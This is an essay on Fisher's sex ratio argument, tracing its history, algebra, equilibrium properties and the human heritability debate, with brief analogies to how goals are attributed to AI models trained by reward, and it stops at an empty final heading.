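# Population equilibria and individual goals in sex ratio theory and in trained AI systems

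## What was Fisher's sex ratio argument about?

Fisher's sex ratio argument explains how natural selection leads so many species to produce males and females in roughly equal numbers. The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher presented it in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. A sex ratio is the share of males among offspring, either in a single brood or in a whole population. Fisher was concerned with the whole population, and he argued that selection moves it toward a state in which parents, taken together, devote as many resources to sons as to daughters. If a son takes the same resources to raise as a daughter, that state has equal numbers of both.

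Humans, fruit flies and farm animals have nearly equal numbers of males and females, even though a population with fewer males should grow faster. One male can fertilize many females, so the size of the next generation depends mostly on the number of females. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* illustrates this with two wasps that lay their eggs in the same host. If each produces five sons and five daughters, the pair has 100 grandoffspring. If each produces one son and nine daughters, the pair has 180. Some insects do have many more females than males.

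The puzzle is clearest in herd animals. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards recalled in Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* that he once asked Fisher why selection had not changed the sex ratio in species where a few dominant males monopolize the mating, and Fisher told him to read the book.

Benefit to the herd can't be the answer, at least while the herd has room to grow, because fewer males would serve the herd better. The biologist George C. Williams pressed this point in 1966. If selection worked for the good of groups, he reasoned, populations with room to grow should have a surplus of females, and populations about to exhaust their food should have a surplus of males. He thought the animals that biologists had studied well showed neither. (As Sober notes, he overlooked the insects.)

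### From Providence to parents

The earliest statistical treatment of the sex ratio attributed it to God. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published a table of London christenings which, according to *Sex and justice* (2014), covered the years 1629 to 1710. Boys outnumbered girls in all 82 years. If each birth were the toss of a fair coin, the probability of this would be less than one half to the power of 82. *An Argument for Divine Providence* concluded that Providence, "working for a good End," balanced the sexes so that every man could find a wife of suitable age and the species would never die out. Arbuthnot explained the extra boys by arguing that men do more dangerous work and die sooner, so Providence makes up the loss in advance.

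The mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli objected that chance accounts for the christenings if the probability of a boy is 18/35 instead of one half. Abraham de Moivre, defending Arbuthnot, replied that a die with 18 white faces and 17 black ones must have had a maker. In Sober's view, they were answering separate questions. Bernoulli described the chance process behind each birth, which requires no aim on the mother's part. De Moivre wanted to know why the odds were 18 to 17, which Bernoulli's account left unexplained.

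Darwin tried to explain the equal sex ratio by natural selection in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871). Suppose a species has too many males, and some pairs tend to produce fewer sons and more daughters than others. More of these pairs' young will find mates, the young will inherit the tendency, and the surplus of males will shrink. Darwin was assuming monogamy, because surplus males go without mates only if each male has one mate. He removed the argument from the second edition (1874) and wrote of the problem that it was "safer to leave its solution for the future."

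Nobody knows why Darwin retracted the argument. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, searched the published summaries of Darwin's letters and found no clue; he suspects that Darwin, who resented revising, misread his own earlier reasoning. Sober points to Darwin's chapters on polygamous apes and early humans, where an argument from monogamy would be of no use. Frank (2002), in *A Touchstone in the Study of Adaptation*, suggests that Darwin came to think his case depended on having as many mated pairs as possible, which would benefit the species. Frank's guess fits the wording of the retraction best, because Darwin there describes his old view as one about advantage to the species. As Osborne observes, the 1871 argument depended instead on which pairs left more young, so if Frank is right, Darwin confused an advantage to particular pairs with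 an advantage to the species.

Carl Düsing, who worked on the problem for his doctorate at Jena, showed in publications of 1883 and 1884 that the argument did not need to assume monogamy. He did this by counting grandoffspring. Suppose a generation of 100 females and 200 males produces 600 young. Each of the young has one mother and one father, so the females average six young and the males average three. A mother can then expect twice as many grandoffspring from a daughter as from a son. These averages stay the same even if a few males father most of the young, so the argument also applies to herd animals. Most sons in a herd may leave no young while a few leave dozens, but when the sexes are equally common, the average son leaves as many young as the average daughter.

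Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, reads Düsing as claiming that selection has given organisms the ability to detect a shortage of one sex among adults and to produce more of it. Düsing cited reports of extra male births after wars. Gardner notes that, taken literally, this would make the sex ratio swing back and forth from one generation to the next, because the population overshoots when every parent switches to the scarce sex at once. In Darwin's account, by contrast, parents do not respond to the sex ratio but differ in their inherited tendencies to produce sons or daughters, and those whose tendency suits current conditions leave more young.

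Two lesser-known writers supplied most of the rest of the argument. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini showed in 1908 that the ratio among newborns is what matters. If many males die young, the survivors have more mates each, which offsets a son's lower chance of surviving, so the deaths don't change the advantage to a mother of bearing a son. He also noticed that the argument tacitly assumes that sons and daughters both inherit and pass on whatever affects the sex ratio. If it passed only from mother to daughter, mothers who produced only daughters would do best. Gini nevertheless rejected the whole principle because of what Gardner considers a simple error of logic.

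In a 1914 paper, J. A. Cobb, a solicitor by training with no academic post, extended the argument to include the resources needed to raise children. Gardner regards this paper as the first nearly modern statement of the argument. Fisher knew the paper but didn't mention it in his book. Gardner (2023), in *R. A. Fisher on J. A. Cobb’s The problem of the sex-ratio*, found that he cited it elsewhere in the year the book came out.

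### The argument in five steps

Fisher's version of the argument uses two terms. Parental investment, which Fisher called parental expenditure, is the food, time and effort a parent puts into an offspring. Reproductive value is the share of the ancestry of distant future generations that an individual, or a whole class of individuals, is expected to contribute.

1. Parents spend on each offspring until it can live independently. Consider all the offspring of one generation at the moment when that spending stops.
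2. Every animal in every later generation has one father and one mother. The males of the generation therefore supply half of all future ancestry and the females supply the other half, which means that the two sexes have equal total reproductive value.
3. Suppose that parents as a whole have spent less on sons than on daughters. Half of future ancestry has then come at a lower price on the male side, so a parent gets more reproductive value for each unit spent on sons.
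4. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce extra sons consequently leave more descendants. The tendency spreads, and total spending on sons rises.
5. The advantage shrinks as the two totals approach each other and vanishes when they are equal. If parents as a whole overspend on sons, the same reasoning applies with the sexes reversed.

Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a trait's fitness depends on how common it and its alternatives are. A tendency to produce sons raises a parent's fitness when sons are scarce and lowers it when they are plentiful, so the best sex ratio for a parent depends on what other parents do.

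Düsing had counted grandoffspring, but Cobb had seen the reason to count distant ancestry instead. In a growing population where men marry younger women, each man has more potential wives than he would among women his own age, so sons produce more grandchildren than daughters do. But those grandchildren arrive later, when the population is larger, so each makes up a smaller share of its generation. A count of grandchildren would therefore favour sons, even though sons and daughters contribute equal shares of future ancestry. Gardner adds that this equality holds for newborns once the proportions of different ages in the population have stabilised, a condition Fisher did not state.

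Fisher's argument predicts that parents in a population will invest equally in sons and daughters overall. This produces equal numbers only if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a daughter took twice as much food to raise as a son, investment would balance at two sons for every daughter, a population sex ratio of two thirds. Cobb had used a smaller difference of this kind to explain why more boys than girls are born. More boys die in childhood, so parents invest less in the average boy, and equal total investment allows for slightly more boys at birth. Gardner points out that the prediction of equal investment requires a little more investment in sons to bring the same proportional gain as a little more in daughters. This may not hold in birds and mammals, which have small broods and care for their young for a long time.

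### What a mother aims at, or where a population settles

One can read Fisher's argument as an account of individual mothers or of the population. On the first reading, each mother behaves as if she were pursuing something, such as the largest possible share in future ancestry. This is a goal attribution, a claim that an individual behaves so as to bring about a certain result. On the second reading, the population changes until it reaches a certain ratio and then stays there. This is an equilibrium prediction, where an equilibrium is a state in which a process of selection stops producing change.

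Biologists pass between the two with great ease. Here is a sentence of each kind:

- A mother should produce whichever sex is rarer, so as to have as many grandoffspring as she can.
- A population comes to rest when its parents spend equally on sons and daughters.

Sober's account of Düsing begins with a parent who "wishes to maximize" her grandoffspring and, within a few sentences, ends with a population that "reaches equilibrium." Elsewhere he describes natural selection as "aiming" at an even ratio, and the quotation marks are his. The wish is obviously shorthand. When mothers differ by inheritance, the behavior that spreads is roughly what a mother would choose if she wanted grandoffspring, even though the mothers want nothing. Gardner describes evolutionary game theory, the branch of biology that grew partly out of this problem, in much the same way. It borrows the mathematics of rational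 choice but replaces reasoning with selection, so that individuals come to behave "as if" they were rational.

Fisher's wording mostly describes the population. In his passage the sex ratio "will so adjust itself," and some parents have "innate tendencies" that cause them to produce too many males. He doesn't describe parents as having goals or monitoring the ratio, though the biologist Alan Grafen finds in Fisher's use of reproductive value a quantity that selection maximizes. W. D. Hamilton, whose *Extraordinary sex ratios* (1967) made the link with game theory explicit, wrote both with and without the language of goals. In his outline of Fisher's argument, he refers only to mating prospects, parents "genetically disposed" to produce males, and an advantage that fades as the ratio nears equality. Yet Gardner also quotes him describing the situation as a play by the individual against the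 population, which makes the mother sound like a player in a game.

A biologist can test the prediction about the population by adding up parental investment in sons and daughters across many broods. To test a claim about mothers, she has to change a mother's circumstances and see whether the sex ratio of her brood changes too. Frank asks whether individual mothers adjust their sex ratios in ways that raise their fitness, and he treats this as a question for experiment.

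He cites one such experiment, by Eric Charnov and colleagues in 1981, on parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on another insect, the host. These wasps tend to lay daughters on large hosts and sons on small ones. Charnov's group changed the mix of host sizes in the laboratory. Hosts of the same size received more daughters when they were large relative to the others, and more sons when they were relatively small. This is good evidence that mothers adjust the sex of their offspring to the hosts available. But Fisher's argument concerns an imbalance between the sexes in the whole population, so the experiment can't show that a mother detects a shortage of males and produces more sons in response.

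People talk about trained AI systems in the same two ways. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. In one common kind of training, a person or another program gives each of the network's outputs a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds the network has a certain policy, which is a mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs. Suppose that developers reward a chatbot for answers that users rate highly. They may report that training has moved the policy toward agreeable answers. They may also say that the model wants to please its users. The first statement describes which answers the scoring has made more likely. The second also implies something about what the model would do in a new situation,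 such as one where the answer that pleases the user is one that training never rewarded.

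## How does the sex ratio reach equilibrium, and what does that leave open?

Fisher gave his argument in words. Biologists now usually use an algebraic version that R. F. Shaw and J. D. Mohler published in 1953, and a small example is enough to derive it.

Suppose 100 mothers raise ten young each, 400 sons and 600 daughters in all, and a son and a daughter need the same resources. When the young grow up, they produce 1,200 offspring in total. By Düsing's reasoning, the males average three offspring each and the females average two. A typical mother, with four sons and six daughters, then has 24 grandoffspring, 12 through her sons and 12 through her daughters. A mother with ten sons has 30, one with five of each has 25, and one with ten daughters has 20.

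Dividing by 24 turns these totals into relative fitness, a mother's success compared with the population average. For the general case, let s be the share of sons in one mother's brood and x the share of sons in the whole population. Her relative fitness is

W = s/(2x) + (1 − s)/(2(1 − x))

The left-hand term is her success through sons and the right-hand term is her success through daughters. Each term contains a 2 because fathers and mothers each supply half of the next generation's parentage. When x is 0.4, a son is worth 1.25 and a daughter 0.83, relative to 1 for an average offspring. The formula assumes the population is so large that one brood doesn't change x.

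| Brood | x = 0.4 | x = 0.45 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sons | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Half sons, half daughters | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.04 |
| All daughters | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.25 |

Some rearranging shows why the scarcer sex loses its advantage at one half:

W = 1 + (s − x)(1 − 2x)/(2x(1 − x))

When males are scarce, 1 − 2x is positive, and a mother beats the average if her share of sons is larger than the population's. When males are plentiful, 1 − 2x is negative, and her share must be smaller. At x = 0.5, 1 − 2x is zero, so her share of sons, s, makes no difference.

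The average of W over all mothers is 1 at every value of x, because the average of s is x, and putting x in place of s leaves one half plus one half. Any measure of success relative to the average must itself average 1, but average success doesn't rise in absolute numbers either. In the simplest models of selection, a gene spreads because its carriers survive or breed better whatever the others do, and average success rises as it spreads. Here average success can fall. Selection favours extra sons at every step as the 100 mothers move from 600 daughters to 500, but if each daughter still has two young, the next generation shrinks from 1,200 to 1,000, and the average mother has 20 grandoffspring instead of 24.

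### How the genes spread

Counting grandoffspring shows which mothers do well, but evolution also requires their genes to become more common. Milchtaich (1992), in *A General Approach to Genetic Equilibria with an Uneven Sex Ratio*, tracks the gene instead of the mother and arrives at the same formula. In a population that is 40% male, males still supply half of the next generation's genes, so a gene copy in a male leaves more copies on average than one in a female. A gene that causes parents to have extra sons occurs in males more often than other genes do. Its frequency is therefore multiplied by W each generation, where s is now the share of sons among the offspring that receive the gene.

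The process can be slow. Suppose that x is 0.4 and a rare gene causes its carriers, both fathers and mothers, to have equal numbers of sons and daughters. The gene becomes about 4% more common each generation, so it takes about 56 generations to become ten times as common.

All of this holds for genes on the ordinary chromosomes, which meet the condition Gini noticed. A gene on the Y chromosome of a mammal passes only from father to son, so it does not reach the grandoffspring a father has through his daughters. If 60% of the young are male and a Y-linked gene causes fathers to have even broods, each daughter produces more grandoffspring on average than each son, yet the gene's frequency falls by a sixth each generation. Hamilton raised this case in 1967 as an exception to Fisher.

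A population can also reach equilibrium at an uneven sex ratio. If every mother has 40% sons and no mother carries a gene for anything else, selection can't change the ratio. Milchtaich shows that at any such equilibrium, however sex is determined, each ordinary gene must be equally common in males and females. He also shows that a new gene will spread if it is more common in the scarcer sex. If it then settles at a stable frequency alongside the old genes, without changing their effects, the new sex ratio is closer to one half than the old one. The population may therefore approach equality in steps, with a long wait for the right mutation before each one.

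### When sons and daughters cost different amounts

The same method shows how the equilibrium shifts when sons and daughters need different amounts of food. If each mother has 12 units of food, and a son takes two units and a daughter one, she can raise six sons, twelve daughters, or a mixture. Broods now differ in size, so the formula has to compare numbers instead of shares. It divides the mother's number of sons by the average number per mother, does the same for daughters, and takes half of the sum.

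Suppose the average mother has four sons and four daughters. A mother who raises only sons has six and scores 0.75, while one who raises only daughters has twelve and scores 1.5. Daughters will therefore become more common. The ratio stops changing when the average mother has three sons and six daughters, because six sons and twelve daughters then both score 1. Each son now has twice as many offspring as each daughter, which offsets the doubled resources needed to raise him. The average mother devotes six units to each sex, and the population produces one son for every two daughters.

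Under Fisher's principle, the resource divided equally between the sexes across a population need not be food. *Balancing the Last Birth* (Lee, Dieckmann and Jeong, 2025) models couples who decide after each birth whether to have another child, with one probability of continuing after a son and another after a daughter. In simulations with probabilities of 0.7 after a son and 0.3 after a daughter, the paper's formula gives an equilibrium of 70% sons, but the last-born children were half sons and half daughters. Lee and colleagues present this as a generalization of Fisher's principle, but it looks more like the original principle applied to a different resource. Each family has one last birth, which a son uses up with probability 0.3 and a daughter with probability 0.7, so at equilibrium sons and daughters use up equal numbers of last births.

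Lee and colleagues' model also shows that counting grandoffspring can be misleading. Parents with extra sons have larger families in the model, so a gene for sons becomes more common for the first two generations, even when the population starts at equilibrium, and loses its advantage only later. Lee and colleagues could prove stability only by averaging the gene's share among males who find a mate and its share among females who do. The half-and-half sum in the food example has the same form.

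Lee and colleagues offer the model as an explanation of why about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Boys die more often in childhood, and parents who lose a child may be more likely to have another. The model produces the observed ratio if the probability of having another child is 0.738 after a son and 0.725 after a daughter. But Lee and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the observed ratio, and the model allows anything from 100 to about 133 boys per 100 girls, so the fit is weak evidence for the model.

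### Many populations with the same ratio

When sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and the population's sex ratio has reached one half, every brood scores 1. The formula then allows any distribution of sex ratios among mothers that averages one half. Every mother could have an even brood, or half could have only sons and the other half only daughters, or there could be equal numbers of mothers with 30% sons and with 70% sons.

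Biologists call it a mixed strategy when each individual varies its own behaviour, and a polymorphism when fixed types coexist. A mother follows a mixed strategy if each birth independently has an even chance of being a son or a daughter. Only about a quarter of such mothers' broods of ten would have exactly five sons. Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, compare two extreme populations at the same equilibrium. In one, all individuals carry a genotype for an even ratio, so the sex ratio shows no inherited variation. In the other, half carry a genotype for all sons and half a genotype for all daughters, so inherited variation is as large as it can be. The second case is not purely theoretical, since Orzack and Hardy cite a 1928 paper by J. T. Patterson on gall wasps with male-producing and female-producing lines.

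W. A. Kolman made the general point in 1960 that, in a large population, selection acts on the average sex ratio a genotype produces, not on the variance among mothers. This is because, for a given x, W is linear in s, so mothers above the line's midpoint are offset by mothers the same distance below it. A genotype that gives half its carriers all sons and the other half all daughters does exactly as well as one that gives every carrier equal numbers of sons and daughters.

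An even brood is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it by selection. Suppose that every mother has an even brood and a single all-son mother appears. In a large population she scores 1, the same as everyone else. If her type grows by luck to one mother in ten, x rises to 0.55, and the all-son mothers score 0.91 while the others score 1.01, so selection reduces the all-son type. But if all-daughter mothers become more common at the same rate, x stays at one half and selection acts against neither type. The two could spread together until no mother with an even brood was left.

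Kolman's neutrality depends on a large population. Jared Verner argued in 1965 that in a small population chance keeps moving the ratio off one half, which gives mothers with even broods an advantage. Taylor and Sauer treated the idea mathematically in 1980. For a mother with an even brood, W reduces to 1/(4x(1 − x)), which is 1 when x is one half and more than 1 everywhere else. The average over all mothers is always 1, so she does better than average whenever the population has too many of either sex. An all-son mother does better than average when there are too many females and worse when there are too many males. She also helps create an excess of males, because in a population of ten mothers her brood raises x to 0.55 if the other nine broods are even.

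The advantage of an even brood is tiny unless the population is small. If each of a thousand mothers has all sons or all daughters at random, the population ratio stays so close to one half that a mother with an even brood gains on average only about one part in a thousand. Chance differences in who survives and breeds can easily outweigh that advantage. Selection in small populations therefore gives some reason to expect even broods, but only a weak one. A field biologist who finds a population ratio of one half still has to examine individual broods to learn what the mothers do.

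### Explaining an end state without its history

The formula also contains no information about a population's starting ratio. A population that starts with 20% males and one that starts with 70% both move toward one half, and their ratios are the same once they reach it.

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument to challenge the view that explaining an event means describing what caused it. A causal explanation of today's even sex ratio would trace its actual history, including what the ratio was in some ancestral population, which mutations appeared, and how fast they spread. Nobody knows that history for most species. Fisher's argument doesn't need it, because it shows that a wide range of starting points would have led to the same result. Similarly, one can explain why a marble lies at the bottom of a bowl from the bowl's shape and gravity, without knowing where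 on the rim it was dropped.

Sober seems right that Fisher's explanation is not flawed for leaving out the population's actual history. Including that history might even make the explanation worse, because a list of mutations would give the impression that different mutations would have produced a different ratio. Fisher's argument may still be about causes, as a defender of the causal view can reply, since it describes what selection would do at each ratio. But it describes what would happen across many possible histories, and it would be equally true of a population that had always been at one half.

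But an equilibrium explanation works only if the process could operate in the population. A sex ratio doesn't evolve if mothers never differ in ways that their offspring inherit, just as the marble would not roll down if the bowl were full of glue. If the ratio was always one half for some other reason, the argument predicts the right number but doesn't explain it. Biologists currently disagree about whether that is the case for humans.

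### Does the explanation hold for humans?

In 2020 Brendan Zietsch and colleagues claimed that the tendency to have sons or daughters is not inherited. According to the University of Queensland's *Boys or girls don't run in families*, they used Swedish registers covering everyone born in the country since 1932, some 3.5 million people with 4.75 million children. They tested whether people whose brothers and sisters had sons were more likely to have sons themselves, since siblings would share some of the tendency if it were inherited. They found no association across about 14 million pairs of cousins.

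The result concerns heritability, the fraction of the differences between individuals that inherited differences account for. The estimate was 0.00058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.00076 to 0.00196, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Almost every measured human trait has a heritability well above that. Zietsch's group concluded that Fisher's principle was "untenable" as a framework for the human sex ratio. They proposed the simpler explanation that cell division produces X and Y sperm in equal proportions, and that a small difference in how many male and female embryos die accounts for the departure from an equal sex ratio.

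Orzack and Hardy accept the measurement but reject the conclusion. They argue that Fisher's process needs inherited differences while the ratio is evolving, but that his argument does not predict whether any will remain at equilibrium. Once the population reaches equilibrium, the evidence of how it got there may be gone. Lehtonen also defended the principle in a published comment, *Fisher's principle remains a plausible explanation for human sex ratio evolution*.

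Orzack and Hardy do not think that the fair division of sperm is a rival explanation to Fisher's principle either. Selection may have produced the XY system because it yields an even ratio, it may have favoured fair cell division for a separate reason, or both processes may have operated together. This selection could date from the origin of apes, of primates or of mammals, in which case humans inherited the result. Orzack and Hardy concede that sex chromosomes may leave Fisher's process little room to operate today, and that nobody has settled whether or when it influenced the human ratio.

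They add that it isn't clear what sex ratio the principle predicts for humans, because the equal-investment rule applies at the age when parents stop investing, and researchers don't know that age well. Slightly more boys than girls are born, and because boys die at a higher rate, the numbers are equal for only a small part of a generation's life. Neither fact is evidence for or against Fisher until researchers know at which age to measure the ratio.

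Zietsch's group replied in 2021, and he and colleagues followed with a simulation study in 2023. According to *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth* (Song and Zhang, 2024), they argued that Fisher's principle doesn't predict that existing heritability will disappear. The equilibrium's neutrality supports this argument. If selection doesn't act on how mothers vary around the average, it won't remove new mutations that make them vary, provided the average holds, so such variation should build up.

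Song and Zhang instead questioned the estimate of zero heritability. A parent's children are a very small sample from which to estimate the parent's tendency to have sons. Someone with one child has either 100% sons or none, whatever the tendency, so the typical error is as large as the true value. With three children, the error is still 58% of the true value. To test the effect on heritability estimates, they took participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and assigned each an invented tendency to have sons, which varied from person to person as height does and had a heritability of 0.43. They then treated the participants' siblings as their offspring, drew the siblings' sexes at random with odds set by the tendency, and estimated heritability from those sexes alone. The estimate was about 0.0007, which lies inside the Swedish interval.

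They also searched the real data for genes that affect the sex ratio and found one rare variant that seemed to lower a carrier's share of sons from 52% to 42%. They warn that the association could be spurious, since neighbouring variants show no sign of it.

In the latest reply from Zietsch's group, *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* (2026), Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues found an error in one of Song and Zhang's calculations. Song and Zhang had calculated that the Swedish study had a probability below 0.1% of detecting a fairly common gene variant that shifts the chance of a son by ten percentage points. But they had used a threshold of statistical significance meant for searches through millions of variants. With the ordinary threshold, the probability is 90%. Harper and colleagues also object to the choice of height, which varies unusually little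 from person to person compared with other complex traits.

The Swedish study's own simulations, however, do not rule out Song and Zhang's claim. If the tendency had the same spread as in the height example and a heritability of 40%, the study would have detected an association only about 13% of the time. With twice that spread, it would have detected one about 92% of the time. The registers therefore make large inherited differences very unlikely, but small ones are hard to exclude.

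Harper and colleagues then asked whether differences too small to detect could still have moved the ratio. Song and Zhang had simulated 800,000 years of human evolution under 40 combinations of mutation rate and mutation size, with the best ratio set slightly above one half. The ratio moved more than halfway to this new value, with heritability still within the range the data allow, in only three of the 40. Harper and colleagues think real human genetics is unlikely to match those three, because thousands of genes usually affect a complex trait. They conclude that Fisher's principle is not a valid framework for the human ratio.

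*Boys or girls don't run in families* also leaves room for differences between families. Neuroscience News has reported research in which the sex of children varied between families more than chance would predict. That doesn't contradict the Swedish result, since mothers can differ without passing the difference on.

Zietsch's group has the stronger case on present-day selection, because any inherited variation in the sex ratio today is slight and would give selection little to act on. Their claim about the past is harder to accept. They treat zero heritability as incompatible with Fisher's process at any time, which assumes that mutations affecting the sex ratio kept arising after the equilibrium was reached. If sex chromosomes leave mutations almost no way to bias the ratio, heritability would be zero now whether or not selection for an even ratio had once helped to establish those chromosomes.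 Evidence from living Swedes can't distinguish between these histories. Comparisons with species that determine sex in other ways would be more useful, and some of those species do show Fisher's process. Orzack and Hardy cite a 1990 experiment in which a fish evolved a balanced ratio by frequency-dependent selection, while Song and Zhang note that evidence is scarce in species with sex chromosomes.

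### Does selection explain why this mother has her trait?

Suppose the process did operate, and a population has reached equilibrium with half of its mothers producing only sons and half only daughters. Fisher's argument explains why the proportions are equal. It is less clear that the argument explains anything about a particular mother who has only sons. She produces sons because she inherited a certain genotype and developed in a certain way.

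Sober drew this distinction for natural selection in general in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read. Explaining that would require looking at Sam's own history, his lessons and his parents. In Sober's view, selection likewise explains the make-up of a population, while inheritance and development explain the traits of its individual members.

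The philosopher Karen Neander objected that the classroom example leaves out the repetition that makes selection powerful. Consider a trait that needs two mutations. If the first is useful by itself, selection spreads it from one individual to millions, giving the second mutation millions of chances to occur in an individual that already carries the first. Without selection, the combination might never have arisen. Selection therefore changes which new variants are likely to appear, as well as sorting existing ones. Neander concluded that it helps to explain how individuals come to have complex adaptations. An admission rule can't help to explain Sam's ability to read in this way, because it doesn't affect which children learn to read.

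Sober replied that this still concerns the population. Cumulative selection may explain why there are individuals with the trait at all, but her parents and her development are again what explain why this individual has it and not some other trait. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to explain an individual's trait. Neander's case is strong if it means explaining why anyone has the trait. But if it means explaining why a particular organism has this trait and not another, Sober's answer is hard to avoid, since the organism's ancestors could have been selected in many ways without changing which genes its parents handed on.

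Even Neander's position is of limited help with the sex ratio. A long history of selection might explain why mothers can reliably produce both sexes, if that ability took many steps to evolve. It would not show which of the many possible mixes of mothers a population has, because at equilibrium an all-son mother, an all-daughter mother and a mother with an even brood are equally fit. To find out why one mother has ten sons, a biologist would have to examine her genes, her development and the conditions in which she bred.

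## Does the argument give each mother a goal?

A biologist who finds equal numbers of sons and daughters in a large population could describe its mothers in at least four ways:

- A mother aims at an even brood. If her first three young are daughters, she tries to have sons next.
- She acts so as to have as many grandoffspring as possible.
- She has inherited a tendency to produce a certain proportion of sons, and she produces it whatever happens around her.
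- Sex chromosomes decide the sex of each offspring, much as a coin toss would, and she has no influence on it.

Aiming at an even brood and maximizing grandoffspring are both as-if goals. A mother with such a goal behaves as if she were pursuing it, whatever goes on in her head. An inherited tendency and random sex determination by chromosomes don't involve even an as-if goal.

An even population fits all four descriptions. If every mother aims for an even brood, the population is even because each brood is. If mothers have fixed tendencies, those tendencies can differ by any amount as long as they average one half. A mother who wants grandoffspring could have any mix of sons and daughters, since every mix yields the same number of grandoffspring in an even population.

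In mammals, the strongest alternative to explaining the sex ratio by mothers' goals is chromosomes, because biologists already know the mechanism. X and Y sperm are about equally common, and Orzack and Hardy report that humans appear to conceive equal numbers of males and females, so the ratio would be close to equal without any action by mothers. They also say that sex chromosomes may leave Fisher's process little room to operate today, citing a 1979 paper by George C. Williams on vertebrates that don't mate with close relatives. Sex chromosomes limit an individual mother too, by removing the easiest way for her to respond, though she might still miscarry embryos of one sex more often or feed one sex less.

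Counting the sons in many separate broods would help a little. If each offspring's sex were determined as if by a coin toss, most broods of ten would not have exactly five sons, so finding five sons in nearly every brood would suggest that mothers somehow balance their broods. But no such count could rule out that mothers have the goal of maximizing grandoffspring.

### Disturbing the ratio

The descriptions predict different behavior when the population's sex ratio is no longer even. Suppose that an experimenter removes a third of the young males partway through the breeding season, which leaves the young 40% male, and that one mother has yet to breed. If she aims at an even brood, she produces equal numbers of sons and daughters and has slightly more grandoffspring than average. If she maximizes grandoffspring, she produces only sons and has 25% more grandoffspring than the average mother.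 If she has a fixed tendency, or if chromosomes determine the sex of her young, the removal does not change how she breeds.

The experimenter could also leave the population alone and remove the first few sons from one mother's brood. A mother who aims at an even brood should then produce extra sons to replace them. In a large, even population, a mother who wants grandoffspring has no reason to replace them, because she can expect as many grandoffspring from another daughter as from another son.

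| Description of the mother | Brood at x = 0.5 | Brood at x = 0.4 | After losing her first sons at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at an even brood | Even | Even | Extra sons |
| Maximizes grandoffspring | Any | All sons | Any |
| Fixed inherited tendency | As inherited | As inherited | No change |
| Chromosomes decide | Even on average | Even on average | No change |

To find out whether each mother has a goal, an experimenter has to watch the mothers themselves. Finding the sex ratio back at one half after twenty generations would show very little about them, because selection among fixed tendencies would produce the same result. The 1990 experiment in which fish evolved a balanced ratio is evidence for Fisher's process, but it doesn't show that any fish responded to a shortage of one sex.

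A mother who doesn't respond may have no goal, or she may be unable to detect that males are scarce. A response is better evidence, but it doesn't settle what she is responding to. A mother who has more sons whenever she meets few males would pass the test at 40%, but she would also have more sons if the experimenter merely hid the males from her. Each further disturbance can rule out some of the remaining explanations. Researchers face much the same problem when they try to work out what goal, if any, a trained AI model has.

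Distinguishing a fixed tendency from the random inheritance of sex chromosomes requires a breeding experiment. *A heritable component in sex ratio and caste determination* describes one on *Cardiocondyla* ants from Hawaii, whose queens lack mammalian-type sex chromosomes. In 12 laboratory colonies, the share of females among the offspring able to breed ranged from 10% to 96%. The researchers took young queens from two stocks that differed strongly, mated them all with males from a third stock, and gave them workers from a fourth to raise their young. The difference persisted, with a median of 91.5% females among the breeding offspring of queens from one stock and 58.5% for queens from the other.

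The mates and the workers came from the same stocks in both cases, so the difference must have come from the queens. It was probably inherited, though the queens had also grown up in different colonies. A queen can inherit a tendency and still adjust it when conditions change, but the experiment deliberately kept conditions the same, so it doesn't show what either kind of queen would do if they changed.

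### If every mother wanted grandoffspring

If one mother in a large population wants to maximize her grandoffspring, she can do so by producing the rarer sex until it is no longer rare. This strategy fails if all mothers use it at once, so the goal of maximizing grandoffspring does not directly explain the even ratio.

Suppose a population is 40% male and has 100 mothers. Each mother sees from the current numbers that males are scarce, so she has ten sons. The next generation then consists of 1,000 males and no females, and there are no grandoffspring. Gardner pointed out that Düsing's version of the argument would make the ratio swing back and forth, but if every mother responds fully, the population dies out before the ratio can swing back.

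These mothers went wrong because a son's value depends on the generation he grows up in, and they judged it by the previous one. A mother who wanted grandoffspring and understood her situation would have to predict what the other mothers were about to do. If she expected too few sons, she would have sons, but the others would reason the same way and there would be too many. An even ratio is the only expectation that doesn't defeat itself in this way. Each mother's brood is then what game theory calls a best response to the others, meaning that no other brood would give her more grandoffspring.

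But if a mother with this goal expects an even population, she is indifferent between broods and has no reason to choose the one that would help keep the population even. Something else has to make the mothers' choices balance. For instance, they might breed one after another, each knowing the running total. The first might have ten daughters, the second would see only females and have ten sons, and so on, until there were 500 of each sex, even though no single brood was evenly split.

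Selection can even out the sex ratio without foresight or a running count of males and females, because inherited tendencies usually spread slowly. Suppose that all the mothers have 40% sons and that one in a hundred switches to having only sons. The population's share of males rises from 40% to 40.6%, so the all-son mothers keep nearly all of their advantage, which shrinks gradually as they become more common. Leaving aside the details of inheritance, they stop gaining when they are one mother in six, because the population is then half male. The other five in six still have 40% sons, so no mother has an even brood, and none has tried to influence the sex ratio.

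Each mother wanting grandoffspring is not enough to make the population's sex ratio even. Mothers must also allow for one another's choices, and something must coordinate them when they are indifferent between sons and daughters. Fisher's argument requires only inherited differences in the sex ratio of offspring, and time.

### The case for talking about goals

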